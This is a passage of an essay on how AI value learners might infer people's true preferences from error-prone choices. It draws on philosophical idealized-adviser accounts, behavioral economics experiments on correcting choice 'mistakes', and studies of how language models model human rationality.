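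Adding a constant to every score leaves the choices unchanged, so the observer can estimate only how the genres compare. If she picks thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and documentaries 10%, and β is 1, their scores are 0.83, 0.14 and −0.96 when the average is set to zero. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that, once she has tried everything, the observer's average error shrinks toward zero under suitable conditions on how fast she learns.

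So people's lapses can be informative, since someone who always picked her favorite would reveal nothing about her other preferences. But this works only because the lapses follow the β model, and with a β of 2 the same choices would give scores half as far apart. Abdel Sadek and colleagues admit that the model doesn't describe a mind with limited powers, because a person would need a perfect estimate of every option's value to follow it exactly. They also assume that a person has one fixed set of tastes to discover. If she used to enjoy comedies and has grown tired of them, the observer will treat her early choices as mistakes about what she likes.

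### Language models as readers of people

Horter and colleagues relied on a language model to detect bias, so it matters what such models assume about people. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) had several models predict people's choices in nearly 10,000 problems about gambles. People's actual choices had a correlation of 0.48 with choosing the gamble that pays more on average. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with that rule, but only 0.61 with people's actual choices. When asked about monkeys instead, it predicted less rational choices, which were closer to those of the humans.

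They also gave the models 47 choices that someone had made between groups of candies, and asked which most strongly suggested that the person liked a particular candy. Choosing one candy over two others, for example, is better evidence than taking the only one on offer. GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.97 with people's ranking, and both were close to the ranking that follows from assuming the chooser is rational. For choices between electric shocks, the correlation with people's ranking was 0.87.

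So people, too, expect others to be more rational than they are, and a system can seem to understand us because it makes the same mistake. This weakens the case for testing a value learner against human judges, as Evans and colleagues did. Their judges allowed for temptation, which everyone knows from experience, but people may be worse at allowing for errors they don't notice in themselves. A learner that assumes people calculate averages correctly might see someone buy lottery tickets because she overestimates her chances, and infer that she enjoys gambling.

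Liu and colleagues ran their tests on candies and shocks in the spring of 2024. Language models have improved a great deal since then, but later work doesn't suggest that the problem has gone away. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), language models that simulated people in business experiments reproduced the direction of human biases, but on average came closer than people to the best decision. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) describes a different failure, in which language models copy what people have done even when that behavior doesn't reveal the relevant preferences. It attributes this partly to the models misinterpreting what people's behavior shows about their wants.

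Other studies look at the choices language models make for themselves. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that models obey the axioms of rational choice more often if they reason before answering. According to the review in *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026), language models choose more consistently than people between gambles but discount delayed rewards more steeply. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that larger and more advanced models often gave rational answers to questions about beliefs but more human-like answers to questions about preferences. If this carries over to judging others, such models should be better at spotting the mistake about Linda, where there is a right answer, than at deciding whether someone should take the 100.

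## Can a better-informed version of the person be the standard?

Whether the woman should take the 100 now might seem to be for her, or a wiser version of her, to decide. A designer who doubts both that one set of rules suits everyone and that people always choose what they want can say that her best choice is the one she would make if she knew more and thought more clearly. This idealized reasoner would differ from person to person because it would start from each person's own wants.

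### Informed selves and informed advisers

The philosopher Richard Brandt applied this idea to desires in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly brings to mind all the relevant facts available. For example, a man who has avoided dogs since one bit him at the age of three might lose his aversion after thinking often enough about how rarely dogs bite. Brandt wanted the process to use only facts and logic, so that nobody else's opinion about which desires are good could affect the result. But he accepted that some desires acquired early in life might survive any amount of information, and would then count as rational, however strange they were.

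Informed people also need different things from uninformed ones. Someone who knows a city perfectly doesn't need a map, but a newcomer does. Peter Railton avoided this problem by asking what a person's informed self would want the actual, uninformed person to want. In *Moral Realism* (1986), he described Lonnie, a traveler who feels ill abroad and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. "Lonnie-Plus", who knows everything about Lonnie's body and circumstances, would want Lonnie to want clear liquids.

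In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, proposed a similar standard for a very powerful AI system. His simplest example is a choice between two boxes, one containing a diamond. You guess that the diamond is in box A and choose A, but it is in box B, so in a sense you want B. For humanity as a whole, the system would work out what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and act where those wishes agreed. Yudkowsky recognized that someone's extrapolated wishes might contradict one another, be hard to predict, or be so far from her present wishes that nobody could easily explain them to her.

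The diamond is an easy case because you lack only one fact, and learning it doesn't change what you want. The woman with the delayed payments already knows the amounts and dates, so what a better-informed version of her would choose depends on what else that version knows and how she learned it.

### Which facts, and in what order?

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel asked how anyone could become fully informed about the lives open to her. He argued that we can learn some things about a life only by living it. Suppose a woman wants to compare life in an Amish farming community, which avoids much modern technology, with life as a musician in a city. If she lives as a musician first, she can't then experience Amish life as most Amish people do, because they have never known the alternative. If she lives on the farm first, that will change how the city seems to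 her. The order of her experiences may therefore change which life she prefers.

The better-informed person could instead forget each life before starting the next. But she would have to recover all the memories at the end in order to choose, and the person who remembered everything would be unlike any of the people who had lived those lives. A computer that could simulate her perfectly might try every order, but even ten lives can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. If different orders gave different results, the designers would still have to decide which results counted.

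Sobel also thought that the informed self might not want what is good for the actual one. She might see her old life as many of us would see life after a severe brain injury, and think she would be better off dead than living it again.

In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), Connie Rosati argues that what we can appreciate depends on our character. A timid man can read about the pleasures of mountaineering, but to know what they are like for a mountaineer, he may have to become less timid. Appreciating every possible life would require traits that no single person can combine. Even someone who managed it might have changed so much that her wishes no longer had any special authority for the person she used to be.

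These objections are serious for any account that requires full information, and for Yudkowsky's proposal, which also imagines people as quicker and better than they are. They are less serious for small corrections, since nobody has to live another life to learn that milk is bad for a dehydrated traveler. But a designer who makes only small corrections must still choose which facts to mention. The woman deciding about the 100 might wait if she hears how many people regretted taking early payments, and not wait if she hears how much others enjoyed spending them. Both facts are relevant, and the order in which she hears them may affect which she finds more important.

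### Why listen to that self?

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asked what could justify preferring the informed self's wishes to the actual person's. We have good reason to seek ideal conditions when we want to find out something independent of us. For example, we consult a working watch because it keeps track of the time. But on the views Enoch criticized, nothing is good for a person independently of what her informed self would want. Her informed self therefore has nothing independent to detect, so it is unclear why its responses should count for more than those she has when she is tired or mistaken. Enoch suspected that philosophers added the ideal conditions mainly to avoid embarrassing results, such as that milk is good for Lonnie.

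Sobel answered in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) that when we want something, we want the thing itself, not our false picture of it. Information gives us a more accurate idea of what we are choosing, so an informed preference is about the real option. This explains why Lonnie's ignorance matters even if what is good for him depends entirely on what he wants.

But it doesn't obviously justify the other improvements. Greater self-control would strengthen the woman's wish for the larger sum relative to her wish for money today, without giving her any new information about the two payments. So a designer who gave her idealized version more self-control would have decided in advance which wish should win.

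Stich's argument about truth also applies here. We can define many slightly different advisers by varying what they know, the order in which they learned it, and how calm or patient they are. A person could ask why she should care about one adviser's approval rather than another's. A pragmatist would recommend the adviser whose suggestions best achieve what she values, but the adviser was supposed to tell us what she values.

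### The rational agent inside the shopper

Economists have had the same dispute about public policy. They traditionally judge a policy by whether it gives people more of what they prefer, and they infer those preferences from people's choices. This stops working when the choices depend on seemingly irrelevant details, such as which food is at the front of a cafeteria counter. Many behavioral economists have responded by trying to identify the error and recover the "true" preference behind it. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, for example, wanted to steer people toward what they would have chosen with full attention, information, thinking power and self-control.

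Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticized this approach in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016). They considered a man called Joe who takes cake when it is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. They also imagined "SuperReasoner", who has Joe's feelings but unlimited powers of attention and reasoning. Reasoning well does not guarantee that SuperReasoner would choose the same food wherever it was placed. The sight of the cake may make him crave it, even if he fully understands that he craves it because it is in front of him.

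Infante and his colleagues therefore say that economists who expect Joe's errors to hide consistent preferences are picturing a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. They found no support for this picture in psychology, which explains choices by processes such as attention and memory. These processes need not have a consistent chooser behind them.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied in *On the Econ Within* (2016) that economists can correct preferences without believing that there is an "Econ" inside us. "Econ" is Thaler and Sunstein's name for the perfectly rational person of economics textbooks. Hausman treats preferences as evidence about what benefits people, and as better evidence when people are well informed and thinking clearly. If Joe has a nut allergy and orders a cake that he wrongly believes contains no nuts, we can say that he would not have ordered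 it had he known, without assuming a second person inside him.

Hausman's reply works for the nuts but not for the display. The food has to be somewhere, so we can't find out what Joe would choose if its position had no influence. Someone who puts the fruit in front for his health may be doing him a favor, but she is relying on her own view of what is good for him rather than on a preference he already had. Sugden proposed that we stop looking for the preference and ask instead whether people have the opportunity to get whatever they turn out to want.

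### Goals and reasoning depend on each other

Suppose a man's employer will add 100 to his pension for every 100 he pays in, and he doesn't join the scheme. He has probably made a mistake if he wants a comfortable old age, but he may have reasoned well if he needs the money now because his mother is ill. On the pragmatic account, we have to know his goals to judge his reasoning, but a value learner has to know how well he reasoned to infer his goals from his choice.

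The rest of this argument goes beyond what Stich or the researchers on value learning wrote. Stich asked how to choose a way of thinking. People who ask this about themselves can often consult their own goals, even if they are sometimes wrong about them. A value learner starts without knowing the person's goals, and moving back and forth between goals and reasoning doesn't help. If it assumes that the man wants a comfortable retirement, it will treat his refusal as a mistake that reveals little about what he wants, so nothing contradicts the assumption. If it assumes that he reasons well, it will infer that he wants money now, and then find that his reasoning served him well.

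Probabilities show the same thing. Let one hypothesis be that he wants a good pension and is careless, and the other that he wants money now and is careful. If each makes a refusal 90% likely, then after he refuses

new odds = old odds × (0.9 ÷ 0.9) = old odds

He could refuse every year for a decade and the odds would not change. This is a small example of the result that even complete knowledge of a person's behavior can't separate what they want from their mistakes.

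To break the circle, the learner needs evidence that is more likely under one hypothesis than the other. For example, the man may have told his sister, when nothing was at stake, that he hoped to retire at 60. If 80% of people who want a good pension would say this, and 20% of people who prefer money now, the remark multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis over the second by four. The learner could also rely on goals that almost everyone has, such as avoiding bankruptcy and severe pain. It still has to assume that such remarks are usually sincere, but this is a much weaker assumption than a complete theory of how people reason.

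The learner's other option is to point out the employer's contribution and ask him whether he would have joined if he had noticed it. If he says yes and signs the form, the learner has good reason to treat the refusal as a mistake. If he says that his mother needs the money, the learner has discovered one of his goals. This is a modest version of the ideal adviser, in which the person learns one relevant fact, then decides for himself.

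His verdict is not final, though. The gambler who thinks his number is due may reject every correction, but on the pragmatic account his approval doesn't make his rule any better. The learner can check whether the rule makes the gambler money without asking him. The gambler's verdict is better evidence of his goals, such as whether he bets for money or for enjoyment, than of how well his methods achieve them.

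### Asking people about their own mistakes

How much these verdicts reveal depends partly on whether people understand the correction. Economists have studied this with a problem that Maurice Allais devised in the early 1950s. In its usual form, you choose between gambles A and B, and then between C and D. A number drawn from 1 to 100 determines what you win:

| Gamble | Number 1 | Numbers 2–11 | Numbers 12–100 |
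|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people choose A and D. But A and B give the same result for numbers 12 to 100, as do C and D. If we ignore those numbers, choosing between A and B is the same as choosing between C and D, so the independence axiom requires A and C or B and D. No set of utilities makes both A and D the better choices. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, A beats B only if 0.11 × *u*($1 million) is greater than 0.10 × *u*($5 million), and D beats C only if 0.11 × *u*($1 million) is smaller.

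Leonard Savage, whose theory contained this axiom, violated it when Allais showed him such a problem in 1952. After thinking it over, he changed his choice and wrote that he had corrected an error. Allais thought the original choices were reasonable, because a guarantee of $1 million is worth keeping, but someone who will probably win nothing anyway may as well try for the larger prize.

Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would side with Savage in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974). They gave 29 people a version of the problem. Those who broke the axiom then read an argument for it, the others read an argument for Allais's position, and everyone chose again. This time, 17 of the 29 made Allais's choices. But when 39 other people rated both arguments before choosing, most choices followed the axiom, although the ratings tended to favor Allais. Sobel's worry about order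 thus arises even with two short arguments and a single problem. Both groups were small, and nobody chose for real money.

A German experiment published in 2024 repeated the first test with 147 people and real payments. Of the 60 who had broken the axiom, 32 changed their choices to obey it after reading Savage's argument. But 33 of the 87 who had obeyed it changed theirs to break it after reading Allais's, so the total number who broke it went from 60 to 61. The arguments did change how people broke it. At first, about as many chose the equivalent of A and D as of B and C. Afterward, 50 chose A and D, and only 11 chose B and C, which neither argument defended. People seemed to give up choices they could not defend and to keep, or adopt, choices they could. One of the two researchers and a different colleague found similar results for the principle of steady discounting, which the woman with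 the delayed payments breaks.

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) first asked 110 people, mostly students, which of six rules from the theory of rational choice they wanted to follow. The rules used colored circles to stand for gambles. For each rule, participants decided whether to let it choose for them or to choose for themselves. They then made 33 choices between gambles, including some that often lead people to break the rules. Finally, they saw each case in which their choices broke a rule they had selected, and could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing. Any of these decisions could determine their pay.

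About 85% of participants selected each rule. To see whether people would accept any rule at all, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each one, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you prefer C to A". Only 11% selected these. Yet people who selected a sensible rule broke it about as often as people who didn't (30% against 24%). When they saw the conflicts, they responded as follows:

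| Rule | Selected it | Conflicts | Changed their choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Did nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the same way when the same choice comes up again | 85% | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Don't switch between two gambles because a third is unavailable | 83% | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| If you take A over B and B over C, take A over C | 83% | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Don't switch because a part that both gambles share is different | 82% | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
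| Don't switch because both gambles gain the same extra part | 83% | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Take the gamble with the better chance of beating every amount | 90% | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six | About 85% | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |

In the remaining cases, people did both or made changes that still broke the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck concluded that many violations, though not necessarily all, are mistakes by people's own standards.

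If any of the violations are mistakes, violations of the last rule in the table are, because a person who wants more money has no reason to take a gamble with a lower chance of exceeding any given amount. Yet people corrected these violations least often. Some may not have understood the explanation, and others may have been tired. People left 31% of conflicts unresolved the first time they faced one for a given rule and 40% the last time, a difference that could be due to chance. In another version of the experiment, in which choosing for oneself cost $1, the figures were 33% and 65%. So a learner can't assume that someone who declines a correction wanted the original result, and its questions may become less useful as it asks more.

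People who accept a correction may not have good reasons either. In an online version with 500 participants, Nielsen and Rehbeck tested only the fifth rule in the table, the independence axiom, and its opposite. When people's choices conflicted with a rule they had selected, they changed the choices to fit it 31% of the time, whether the rule was the axiom or its opposite. Those who scored below average on a short reasoning test were about twice as likely to change their choices as to drop the axiom (36% against 17%), while those who scored above average did each about equally often (27% against 30%). Stanovich and West treated the answers of abler people as a sign of which norm is right, and by that standard, these results give the axiom little support. One participant said that the choices that broke the rule had been the hardest to make, and added, "I ended up switching them all back to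 what the rule would pick". People who are unsure what they want may be using the rule to form a preference they didn't have before.

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalyzed Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory data, adjusting for repeated choices by the same person and for differences in the number of questions per rule. They asked whether people changed their choices to fit a sensible rule more often than to fit its opposite. The difference held up for only two rules, the second and third in the table. They then tested the second rule on 451 new participants in a preregistered study and confirmed the original findings, with smaller effects. They suggested that people find it harder to see that they have broken a more complex rule. Their failure to find a difference for the other rules is weaker evidence than it may seem, because few people selected the opposites.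 For the rule about choosing the same way twice, there were only seven conflicts with the opposite to compare.

*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) distinguishes experiments that explain a rule in the abstract and ask people to endorse it from those that confront people directly, and notes that both involve some "preaching". This difference may explain part of the disagreement. A rule is easy to accept when nobody has argued against it, but Slovic and Tversky's participants read an argument for the other side. A learner that proposed corrections would also have to choose how to present them, and could influence the answers by giving only the case for changing. A fairer procedure would present both arguments, make it as easy to refuse as to accept, and ask again on another day. Even then, the person's answer would only be evidence of what she wants, though probably better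 evidence than her original choice.

### Norms for a role

Designers could also stop looking for an idealized reasoner. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow standards that suit its social role, such as that of an assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate and agree on those standards. They object to treating anyone's preferences as the target, because preferences change and conflict across situations. They also object to adding up many people's preferences, because this mixes judgments about a particular standard with overall liking. A rater may think one answer is more honest but prefer another because it flatters her.

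Human professions already work partly this way. A good financial adviser explains the options, declares any commission, and asks for a decision. She doesn't carry out her clients' every impulse or try to work out what they would want after living every possible life. An assistant that helps people save might have to point out once that a choice conflicts with an earlier plan, offer to lock the money, and release it after a day's notice. It could do all this for the woman with the delayed payments without deciding whether her impatience was a mistake.

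This is an advantage, especially where more than one interpretation of a person's choices is reasonable. But the norms don't remove the need to interpret people. If she tells the assistant to help her save "as much as she can afford", it has to judge what she means, and the overconfidence that led her to overspend may also have influenced her instruction. The people who negotiate the norms can also reason badly, and some have more power than others. A bank that earns money from early withdrawals will prefer a lock that is easy to open, and customers may not notice why the lock was designed that way.

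The proposal also does not fully avoid idealization. If the right norms are those that informed and reasonable people would accept, designers have to say what such people are like, and they face Sobel's and Enoch's questions again. Designers can avoid those questions by using the norms that people actually accept, but then a group of savers could agree on a rule that leaves them all poorer. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants often kept gambles that were worse by a rule they had chosen themselves.
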